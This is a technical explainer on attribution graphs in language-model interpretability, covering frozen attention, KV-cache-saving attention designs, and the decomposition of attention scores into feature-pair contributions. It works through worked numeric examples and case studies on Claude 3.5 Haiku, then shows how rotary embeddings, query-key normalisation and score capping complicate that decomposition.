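# Attribution graphs and efficient attention: sliding windows, shared keys and values, and latent compression

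## Attention, the key-value cache and attribution graphs with frozen attention

An attribution graph is a map of how a language model produced a particular output. Its nodes are mostly features, which are directions in the model's activations that usually have a describable meaning, such as "Texas" or "inside an acronym". Each edge is a number that gives how much one feature raised or lowered another. Researchers at Anthropic published the method in March 2025, and others have since applied it to open models.

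The method does not explain attention, the operation that moves information between words. Developers have been redesigning attention because its original form needs a lot of memory on long inputs. To work out which parts of an attribution graph still apply after these redesigns, we need to know something about how attention is computed.

### The residual stream and one attention head

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each layer updates the vector at every position, called the residual stream, using an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Both parts read from the residual stream and add their output to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into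 one number per vocabulary token, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

The residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the sum of every output so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that you can therefore multiply two layers' matrices together to compute how strongly the later layer reads the earlier one's output, even when many layers lie between them. They called these products virtual weights, and attribution graphs depend on them.

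An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own result to the residual stream. Suppose one head is working at position *i*:

1. The head multiplies the residual stream at position *i* by a matrix W_Q. The result is the query, a short vector of often 64 or 128 numbers.
2. It multiplies the residual stream at each position *j*, up to and including *i*, by a matrix W_K. This gives one key per position.
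3. The dot product of the query with a key is the attention score for that position. (Most models also divide by a constant.)
4. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. The outcome is the attention pattern, a set of positive weights that sum to one.
5. A third matrix, W_V, turns the residual stream at each position *j* into a value, and the head averages the values using the attention pattern as weights.
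6. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps that average back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds it at position *i*.

If there are only two positions, with attention scores of 1.39 and 0, the exponentials of the scores are about 4 and 1, so the attention weights are about 0.8 and 0.2.

The four matrices work in pairs. Writing x for the residual stream and α for an attention weight, the whole head reduces to two lines:

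score(i, j) = x_i · (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

output(i) = sum over j of α(i, j) × (W_O W_V) x_j

The first line is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second contains the OV circuit, the product W_O W_V, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this separation in very small models. A head that attends back to "keep" can make "mind" more likely after "in" and "bay" more likely after "at". But it copies the same information from "keep" in both cases, so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

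### Why the key-value cache grows

A language model writes one token at a time, and each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The keys and values of earlier tokens therefore stay the same as the text gets longer, so the software stores them in the key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. It doesn't store queries, because the model uses each one only once.

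The cache holds a key vector and a value vector for every token, in every head of every layer. For an illustrative model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer, 128 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, that comes to half a megabyte per token. At 131,072 tokens, the cache for a single conversation takes 64 gigabytes. The model's weights take the same space regardless of the conversation's length. A larger cache also slows generation, because the model must read all of it to produce each new token.

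Developers have found several ways to cut the cost:

- Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values.
- Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's design, stores one small vector per token and rebuilds the keys and values from it.
- Sliding-window layers attend only to the most recent tokens and can drop the rest.
- Other designs select a subset of earlier tokens to attend to, which saves reading, or merge several tokens into one entry, which saves storage.

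Many models combine these methods. Google's Gemma 4 mixes local layers, which attend to a recent window, with global layers, which attend to the whole context, and also shares keys and values between heads. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that the local layers have 16 sets of keys and values and the global layers have four. In the six steps above, sharing and compression change how the model computes keys and values, while windows and selection change which positions enter the softmax.

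### Features, transcoders and the replacement model

A single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a network in terms of its neurons. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to undo this spreading. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary.

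An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how an MLP turned its input into its output. The virtual-weight trick fails there too, because the MLP is nonlinear. A transcoder can stand in for the MLP because it takes the MLP's input and predicts its output through a layer of sparse features. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. They also used the transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers, with a method that separates what depends on the prompt from what is fixed in the weights.

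*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the attribution graph from this work. It used cross-layer transcoders, whose features each take their input from a single layer's residual stream but help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each feature has an encoder vector, the direction it responds to, and decoder vectors, the directions it writes. Its activation is the dot product of the encoder vector with the residual stream, set to zero if it falls below a threshold. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the MLP outputs and penalises having many features active at once. The largest dictionaries had 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with roughly a hundred active at each token.

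Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model, which on its own is a rough copy of the original. The best one for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in half of the test cases. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the exact difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction at every layer and position. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They have no interpretation. With the corrections, the "local" replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly.

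The corrections force that exact match, so evidence that the explanation is right has to come from interventions. When the researchers switched off one feature and measured the change in another, the effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence computed from the graph. One layer after a perturbation, its effects in the local replacement model also pointed in much the same direction as in the original model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. A graph is a decent source of hypotheses about mechanism, but each hypothesis still needs its own test.

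Per-layer transcoders, which each replace a single MLP, take less compute to train, and most open models have only those, but they produce worse graphs. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. On another prompt, 37% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes, compared with 61% for the cross-layer version. However, cross-layer transcoders can compress away real structure. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they collapsed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features into the first layer, along with an interaction in which Copenhagen and Denmark features seemed to reinforce each other.

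### The edge formula, and why freezing makes it linear

Take a source feature *s* with activation a_s and a target feature *t* in a later layer. The edge between them is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where w is the virtual weight, the amount by which one unit of *s* raises the input to *t*. For a path that runs through a single attention head, the weight is

w(s→t) = α × (e_t · W_O W_V d_s)

Here d_s is the decoder vector of the source, e_t is the encoder vector of the target, and α is the head's attention weight from the target's position to the source's position. The bracket is the OV weight, which depends on the trained matrices and not on the prompt.

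For example, if the source activation is 2, the OV weight is 0.5 and the attention weight is 0.8, the edge is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The source feature therefore adds 0.8 to the target's input.

A real edge is a sum of many such terms. The sum covers every head, chains of heads in successive layers, all the layers a cross-layer feature writes to and, where source and target are at the same position, the direct path along the residual stream. The software computes this sum with a single backward pass from the target. It stops the gradient at everything nonlinear, which means it treats each nonlinear quantity as a constant with the value it had on this prompt. These quantities are the MLP outputs (whose role the transcoder features have taken over), the attention patterns, and the normalisation denominators (the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before each layer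 reads it).

The attention pattern, α, is the important one to freeze. A head's output is α times a fixed matrix times the residual stream. If α is constant, doubling the residual stream doubles the output, and the contributions of separate features add up. But α is the softmax of a product of two residual-stream vectors, and when it can vary, the output is no longer a sum of separate contributions. Elhage and colleagues had already described a solution as a thought experiment, in which the model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again using the recorded patterns. In the attention-only models they studied, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

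With everything frozen, a feature's incoming edges and constant bias terms sum exactly to its input before the threshold. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, consider this exactness the main advantage over earlier feature circuits. Those relied either on switching off features one at a time, which requires one model run per feature, or on faster but less accurate gradient estimates.

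Even for a short prompt, the complete graph can have millions of edges, which is too many to inspect. A pruning step scores each node by the total strength of its direct and indirect paths to the output, then removes the lowest-scoring nodes. By default, this removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

### What freezing leaves out

The edges measure exactly what each feature contributed given where the heads attended, but they don't capture what made the heads attend there.

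The small example shows how large that gap can be. The two positions again have scores of 1.39 and 0, but now suppose that the source feature also enters the head's key, so that each unit of activation raises the first score by 1. In the frozen graph, doubling the activation from 2 to 4 doubles the contribution from 0.8 to 1.6. In the real head, the attention weight also rises from 0.8 to about 0.97, so the contribution is about 1.93. Deleting the feature in the frozen graph only removes its contribution of 0.8. In the real head, deleting it also lowers attention to the first position to about 0.35 and raises attention to the other from 0.2 to about 0.65. This more than triples the other token's contribution, an effect that no edge in the frozen graph represents.

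Ameisen and colleagues' introductory example is a likely case of this. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each goes from features for the word to features for outputting its first letter in the right place, then to a "say DAG" feature and the output. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They hypothesize that it matters mainly by steering attention, perhaps by helping the heads find the words that still need a letter. "National" may also do little here because the N is already in the prompt, and a graph with frozen attention would look much the same in either case.

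In other cases, freezing attention clearly leaves out an important part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another, which is the interesting part. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this sort. They acknowledge that they focused their case studies on behaviour where attention is not the crux, so the published successes are a favourable sample.

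An edge also doesn't show which heads contributed to it, because it sums over all heads and all chains of heads. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) aims to fill both gaps by explaining the attention scores through pairs of features and recording each head's share of an edge.

### Which models have public attribution graphs

Making a graph takes open weights and a trained transcoder for every MLP in the model. The main public tool is circuit-tracer, an open-source library that Hanna and colleagues wrote with Anthropic's support. It originally worked only with models from a fixed list. Decode Research's *Releases*, the project's change log, shows that since January 2026 it accepts any model in the common Transformers format, provided someone describes the model's layout and supplies transcoders. In practice the transcoders are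 the bottleneck. The sets available as of version 0.5.0, from April 2026, are these:

| Model | Developer | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Google | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Gemma-3, 270M to 27B | Google | per-layer, some cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Meta | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | Meta | per-layer |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Alibaba | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | cross-layer |

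The GPT-OSS entry comes from a *circuit-tracer* package page that a contributor published from a separate copy of the project, so it deserves a little more caution than the rest. The list includes no DeepSeek models.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, makes graphs on request without any programming. It started in June 2025 with Gemma-2 2B and also lets researchers upload graphs of other models. It added Qwen3-4B that August (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*) and Gemma 3 the following January (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). In April 2026 it added graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include nodes for attention as well as for MLPs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) credits these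 graphs to the research group OpenMOSS. In October 2026 the menu of Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* still listed April as the date of the latest circuit-tracer update.

Attribution graphs are also limited to short prompts. The number of active features grows with every token, which slows the computation and enlarges the table of edges, and the Qwen3-4B graphs launched with a limit of 64 tokens. Efficient attention is meant for inputs thousands of times longer. A sliding window usually covers all of a 64-token prompt, so a graph of that prompt cannot show what the window would cut off in a longer one.

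Outsiders cannot tell which attention design the leading closed models use. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI developers, gave OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Mistral and Midjourney no points for basic information about their models, a category that includes architecture. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models scored, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced. Anthropic was not among the six, but it did not disclose the architecture of its 2026 model Claude Opus 5, according to the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subject of the most detailed attribution graphs so far, is also a closed model, so outside readers cannot learn from those graphs how well the method works on any particular efficient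 attention design.

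## Explaining attention scores as interactions between features

Kamath and colleagues explained why a head attended where it did by splitting its attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position the head attends from and one at the position it attends to. They call this QK attribution. A head loading is the amount that a head contributed to an edge.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

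The attention score is x_i · W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. It is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each residual stream when the other is fixed. So if you write each residual stream as a sum, you can multiply out the score as in (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream supplies the sums. It rewrites the vector at any position as

x = (sum over features f of a_f d_f) + b + ε

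Here a_f is the activation of a feature and d_f its decoder vector. The bias b is the same for every token, and the error ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Putting this expression in on both sides gives

score(i, j) = sum over f and g of a_f a_g (d_f · W_QK d_g) + terms that involve a bias or an error

where f runs over the features active at the query position and g over those active at the key position. Nothing is approximate here. The terms add up to the score.

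In an invented example, one feature is active on each side. The query-side feature means "a name comes next" and has an activation of 2. The key-side feature means "this is a name" and has an activation of 3. If the weight between them, d_f · W_QK d_g, is 0.2, then the pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2. The full expansion might look like this:

| | Key: "this is a name" | Key: bias | Key: error |
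|---|---|---|---|
| **Query: "a name comes next"** | 1.20 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| **Query: bias** | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| **Query: error** | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

The nine entries sum to a score of 1.39. A real table has a row or column for every active feature. The software sorts the entries by size and shows each one beside the descriptions of its two features.

Each entry depends on both of its features, so you can't divide the score among single features the way a frozen graph divides a feature's input. In the example, deleting the query feature removes the top row, worth 1.25, and deleting the key feature removes the first column, worth 1.37. Deleting both removes only 1.42, because the row and the column both include the 1.20 entry.

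*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already applied the expansion to a small model trained on the board game Othello, to find which pairs of features made one position attend to another. The expansion also has a version that needs no prompt, because the weight d_f · W_QK d_g depends only on trained matrices. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats this weight as a potential contribution that becomes real only when both features are active. Kamath and colleagues' main advance was to connect the expansion to the attribution graph, so that a researcher knows which of the model's many attention scores are worth expanding.

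### Finding the heads that carry an edge

In a graph built on transcoders, it is impractical to identify which heads carried an edge. Suppose two features are four attention layers apart in a model with 32 heads per layer. At each layer, the information can pass through any of the 32 heads or stay in the residual stream, which gives 33 options and a total of 33⁴ routes, or about 1.2 million. There are more if you count the positions at which a route can stop along the way. The number of routes grows exponentially with the distance between the layers. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

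Kamath and colleagues avoid edges that run through chains of attention heads. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between features in adjacent layers. Information that travels further has to pass through features in the layers between, which they call checkpointing. An edge can still involve several heads in the same layer.

Each edge then has three parts: one that went through attention, one that went through the MLP and one that stayed in the residual stream. The attention part is

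sum over heads h of a_s a_t (v_t · W_O W_V v_s) × α_h

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their decoder vectors, and the two matrices and the attention weight α_h belong to head h. Each term of the sum is one head loading. With activations of 2 and 1, a head with an OV weight of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 0.8. A second head with an OV weight of 0.6 and an attention weight of 0.05 has a loading of 0.06. The first head carries 93% of what went through attention, so its scores are the ones to explain.

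This formula differs from the edge formula for transcoders, which used the target's encoder vector and left out the target's activation. A transcoder's encoder is part of the replacement model, but an autoencoder on the residual stream doesn't replace any part of the original model, and Kamath and colleagues use its encoder only to find which features are active.

To investigate a prompt, you start with an edge between two positions, look up which heads have high loadings on it, and open the sorted list of feature pairs for those heads at those positions.

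Checkpointing has a drawback in the MLPs. Unlike transcoders, autoencoders on the residual stream leave the real MLP in place between two sets of features. The edge between two such features therefore has to rely on a gradient, the slope of the MLP's output with respect to its input, measured at the input this prompt produces.

Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. If one feature adds 3 to its input and another subtracts 2, its output is 1. Gradient-based attribution assigns +3 to the first feature and −2 to the second, but removing the first feature lowers the output by only 1, from 1 to 0. On a prompt where the neuron is off, both features get an attribution of zero. Kamath and colleagues warn that such attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the prompt at hand.

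They considered keeping the transcoders and either adding autoencoders on the output of each attention layer or replacing the attention layers with multi-token transcoders, an interpretable stand-in for attention. In both cases, reconstruction errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. Without transcoders, their graphs explain attention better than the original graphs do, but explain MLPs less well.

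### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds "Sally"

The original graph for the Aunt Sally prompt did not show why Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to the earlier "Sally". The behaviour is an example of induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence the way it went the first time. Information has to move twice. First, the information that the preceding word is "Aunt" moves to the first "Sally". Attention at the second "Aunt" then uses it to locate that "Sally" and retrieve information from it.

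Kamath and colleagues began with the second movement, tracing the edges into the output "Sally" and into features for saying "Sally" back to the earlier word. A small set of heads carried these edges. The feature pairs behind those heads' scores suggested two overlapping heuristics, one for finding any name and one for finding the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, the researchers picked heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They turned down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where they fed into these heads' keys. They left the values unchanged, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. After the intervention, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Evidently, the model still represented that a name should follow, but could no longer find the right one.

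They needed to change a surprising number of heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending to it and compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they got the same result by steering fewer than half as many heads. Freezing attention caused the gap in the original graphs, but it is useful in experiments. If later heads do compensate, an intervention on one head can have a weak effect even when the explanation of that head is correct.

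For the first movement, they examined the edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". Most of these connected an "Aunt" feature to a feature indicating that the previous token was "Aunt", and nearly all the strong edges went through the same few heads. The largest contributions to these heads' scores came from first-name features in the query and features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", in the key. The heads therefore seem to attend to a title because the current token is a name, not just because the title is one token back.

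That account is incomplete because Kamath and colleagues left position out of the analysis. If a text mentions several people with titles, the model has to match each name to its own title, which is usually the nearest one, so distance must matter too. The steering experiment covers only the search for "Sally", so the attribution is the only evidence for how "Sally" got its label.

A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why a table of feature pairs is more informative than a list of features. After the second "Aunt Mary", the model correctly adds "Sue". Features for "Mary" in the query interact with features for "the token after Mary" in the key. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak, so the head must be making at least two separate comparisons and adding the results. The query-side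 bias also interacts with general name features in the key, which suggests that these heads favor names regardless of context.

### How it checks that a banana is yellow

The method filled in a step that researchers already expected in the induction case, and it revealed an unexpected mechanism in a second case.

Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "no" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model uses the obvious method of working out the color of a banana and comparing it with the one in the question.

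Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to a feature for discordant statements. Each feature was active on only one of the two prompts. Both received strong inputs from the word "banana", mostly from general noun features, along with some banana features. These inputs differed slightly between the prompts, but the differences didn't explain why one set led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant".

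One group of heads, which they named concordance heads, carried the edge in the yellow case, and another group, the discordance heads, carried it in the red case. Both attend from the color back to "banana". The pair of yellow and banana features raises the score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while red and banana do the reverse. When the heads attend to "banana", their OV circuits turn information from that token into a signal of plausibility in concordance heads and of discord in discordance heads.

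Here the attention scores determine the model's answer by setting which head attends to "banana". The information passed on from that token is nearly the same in both cases. A graph with frozen attention would therefore not show the comparison of color and fruit.

Interventions support this account. On the yellow prompt, the researchers increased one red feature and decreased one yellow feature in only the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No" at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of one of these heads could also change the answer, and scaling several made the effect stronger.

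Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so the model needs a match from all of them to answer "Yes", while one strong mismatch is enough for "No". Their experiments don't test this explanation directly.

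The same heads also seem to check sums. When the model is asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, a feature on "23" that represents numbers five apart interacts with the "5" in the question. This interaction raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads. If the question has a 6 instead of the 5, the effects reverse. It isn't clear that the model computes the sum before making this comparison.

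The eigenvalues of W_QK, which don't depend on the autoencoder's features, also support the roles inferred from those features. They are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that the head attends when the two sides match along some direction, and a negative one means that it attends when they conflict. It remains unclear how many kinds of property these heads can check and what their OV circuits read from the attended token.

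In another case, a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" had led researchers to guess that some heads invert meanings. Kamath and colleagues found that features for "opposite" contribute to the queries of the heads connecting "small" to "large". When they suppressed these features, the model began to output synonyms of "petit".

All these results come from chosen prompts on one closed model. The interventions are good evidence that the named features steer the named heads on those prompts, but weaker evidence of what the heads do elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues don't expect a head to keep the same role over a wider range of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for investigating individual heads across that wider range.

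### What rotary embeddings do to the expansion

The expansion above is for what Kamath and colleagues call vanilla attention, where the score is a dot product of two linear maps of the residual stream. Current models change the score in ways the expansion doesn't cover. In a footnote, Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that rotary position embeddings break the vanilla-attention assumption. They add that the basic idea extends to "all common attention architectures we are aware of", but don't demonstrate it. Checking how far this claim holds takes some algebra.

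A rotary position embedding (RoPE) turns each query and each key by an angle that grows with its position in the text. If you rotate two vectors by the same angle, their dot product doesn't change, so the score depends only on the difference between the angles, and therefore on the distance between the tokens. Writing R for the rotation that corresponds to that distance, the score becomes

score(i, j) = x_i · (W_Qᵀ R W_K) x_j

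The head now has a different QK matrix for every distance between positions. On a given prompt, you know that distance, so you can put in the right rotation and expand as before, and the terms still add up to the score. But two features no longer have a single weight between them, because the weight depends on the distance.

For a simple case, suppose that a rotation of 30 degrees per token acts on a query feature and a key feature that match perfectly when they are at the same position. Their contribution is the cosine of the angle between them:

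| Distance in tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribution** | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The same two features raise the attention score at a distance of one token, have no effect at three and lower it at six. A real head splits its vectors into many pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed, some so slowly that they hardly change over thousands of tokens. The effect of distance is therefore more complicated than a cosine in a real head, but a description of how two features interact still needs to include the distance between them.

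*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measured such curves in a small language model. It split the W_Q and W_K matrices into simple components and computed the interaction of each query component with each key component at every distance. Some interactions changed strongly with distance and others hardly at all. In the most striking pair, the query component was active on 96.7% of tokens and the key component on 99.8%. The two interacted strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones, in several heads. Deleting this query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them, while deleting other query components made no visible difference.

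The same query component also interacted with a key component that was active on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This interaction was strongest when the key token was further back. This one query component helps the heads attend to both recent tokens and the last syntactic boundary, depending on the key's content and distance.

In QK attribution, an autoencoder would probably put a direction that is active on almost every token into its bias. With rotary embeddings, the "bias with bias" entry in the table can vary with distance. It may account for much of a head's preference for nearby tokens, even though it looks like the least interesting entry.

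You can also keep one fixed QK matrix per head and move the rotation elsewhere. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, derived this rewriting for their tracing method, ACC++. In the notation used here, it replaces the two residual streams with

x̃_i = W_Q⁺ R_i W_Q x_i and x̃_j = W_K⁺ R_j W_K x_j

where R_i and R_j are the rotations for the two positions. W_Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_Q, a matrix that maps a query back to a residual-stream vector that would produce it. Applying W_Q to x̃_i makes W_Q and W_Q⁺ cancel, which leaves R_i W_Q x_i, the rotated query. The keys work in the same way, so

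score(i, j) = x̃_i · (W_Qᵀ W_K) x̃_j

The matrix in the middle is the same at every distance. A similar step absorbs the bias vectors that some models add to their queries and keys.

The cancellation requires W_Q and W_K to have full rank, meaning that every possible query and every possible key can come from some residual-stream vector. In practice they also have to be well-conditioned, because a pseudoinverse greatly magnifies rounding errors when a matrix is close to losing full rank. Franco and colleagues checked the condition number, which compares how much a matrix stretches its most and least stretched directions. It was below 1,000, and usually far below, for every head in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. Models with a different design would need to be checked separately.

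The rewriting is convenient because each head's matrix needs only one analysis. Distance still has an effect, but through the features instead of the matrix, because a feature's decoder vector now becomes a different vector at each position.

Some recent models use less rotation. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes ordinary rotary embeddings in the local layers and a partial version in the global layers that rotates only a quarter of the coordinates. The other three quarters contribute the same amount at any distance, as in vanilla attention. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a 48-layer model with no position encoding in its global layers, so a pair of features has the same weight there at any distance. In these models, rotation complicates the explanation least in the layers that attend furthest back.

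### Normalised queries and keys

Many current models also normalise each query and key before taking the dot product, which keeps very large scores from destabilising training. The Gemma 4 report lists this step, and Raschka notes that Gemma 3 already had it. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* includes a Qwen-style model from November 2026 that combines this normalisation with rotary embeddings and grouped-query attention.

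The normalisation step divides a query by a measure of its own size, which depends on everything in the query, so the score is no longer bilinear. Attribution graphs already deal with the normalisation of the residual stream by recording the denominators on the prompt being studied and treating them as constants, and the same method works here. The learned scaling factors are already constants and can be absorbed into the matrices. The contributions from feature pairs then add up to the exact score again.

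Freezing the denominators of the normalisation ensures that the contributions of a query's parts sum to the score. If you computed the contributions from the true derivative of the normalisation, they would sum to zero, because doubling an entire query leaves the normalised query unchanged.

However, freezing the normalisation misses the effect a feature has on the score by changing the query's length. Suppose a query has two parts at right angles, one of size 3 from feature A and one of size 4 from feature B, so its length is 5. The key has length 1 and points in the same direction as A. If normalising means dividing by length, the score is 3/5 = 0.6, and the expansion attributes all of it to A and none to B.

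If we delete B, the query's length falls to 3 and the score rises to 1. B had been lowering the score by 0.4 by adding to the query's length, but its entry in the table is zero. If we double A instead, the frozen expansion overstates the effect. It predicts a score of 1.2, which is impossible for two vectors of length 1, while the true score is about 0.83. The list of pairs accounts exactly for the score on this prompt but is a poor guide to the effect of a large intervention.

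### Capped scores

Gemma 2, Google's open model family from 2024, limits its scores in a different way. As *Gemma 2* (2024) describes, every attention layer replaces the score with

50 × tanh(score / 50)

The hyperbolic tangent is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so the capped score stays between −50 and 50. Capping barely changes a score of 5, which becomes 4.98, but reduces a score of 60 to 41.7.

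The pairs' contributions still add up to the raw score before the cap, but not to the capped score. If two pairs each contribute 30, the raw score is 60. Removing one pair lowers the raw score by 30, but lowers the capped score by only 14.8, from 41.7 to 26.9. You could multiply every contribution by 41.7/60 to make them sum to the capped score, which freezes the cap in the same way as a denominator. Each contribution would then be 20.8, which is still more than the 14.8 lost by removing one pair. It is cleaner to explain the raw score and treat the cap as a separate step before the softmax. The cap never changes which of two positions has the higher score.

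How much this matters depends on how large the attention scores in Gemma 2 get. Evidence from the model's similar cap on its final logits, set at 30, suggests that it could matter a lot. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that the raw logits in its tests were typically 1.4 times the cap. A linear approximation predicted the largest effect of an intervention to within 28% in Gemma 2, compared with 2 to 6% in models that don't cap their logits. Removing the cap eliminated most of the difference. These measurements concern the output, not attention, so the size of the problem in attention layers is still unknown. Researchers could measure it in Gemma-2 2B, which has public attribution graphs.

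The footnote in Kamath and colleagues' paper is still mostly correct under these three changes. With rotary embeddings and normalisation, the pairwise terms still sum to the score on a given prompt. With capping, they sum to the score before the cap is applied. Other researchers have used related decompositions. The Qwen3-1.7B graphs that Lin and colleagues added to Neuronpedia list the pairs of query and key features that contribute most, along with totals for single features, although for sparse replacement units and not for the model's own heads. The footnote is weaker as a claim about explanation, because a feature pair that had one weight in vanilla attention can have a different weight at every distance in a current model, and its effect also depends on the size of everything else in the query and key.

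### A score is not yet an attention pattern

The method explains attention scores, but a head uses attention weights, which the softmax computes from the scores of all positions. A contribution of 1 to a position's score multiplies the odds of that position by about 2.7. This raises an attention weight of 0.80 to 0.92, but a weight of 0.99 only to 0.996. The same entry in the table can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the rest of the prompt.

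In vanilla attention, some entries have no effect on the attention pattern, even when they are among the largest in the list. A query feature paired with the key-side bias adds the same amount to the score of every position, leaving aside differences in normalisation, and adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax output. Rotary embeddings change this too, because the amount then varies with distance and no longer cancels out.

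One way to deal with competition is to explain the difference between two scores. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a head that attends to one name in a sentence and not to another. Both scores have the same query, so their difference is

x_i · W_QK (x_j − x_k)

which is again bilinear and can be expanded in the same way. Whatever the two positions share drops out, and the remaining terms answer the more useful question of why the head chose this word over that one. The paper split the vectors by which earlier layer or head had written them, but nothing prevents a split by features.

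This works well when there are two obvious candidates. In a long document there may be thousands, and a head may attend to one token because something lowered the scores of all the others. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms, including negative ones, for every position, and some of their findings, such as those about discordance heads, depend on this kind of inhibition. But they had no automatic way to identify the important inhibitory terms and had to find them by inspection.

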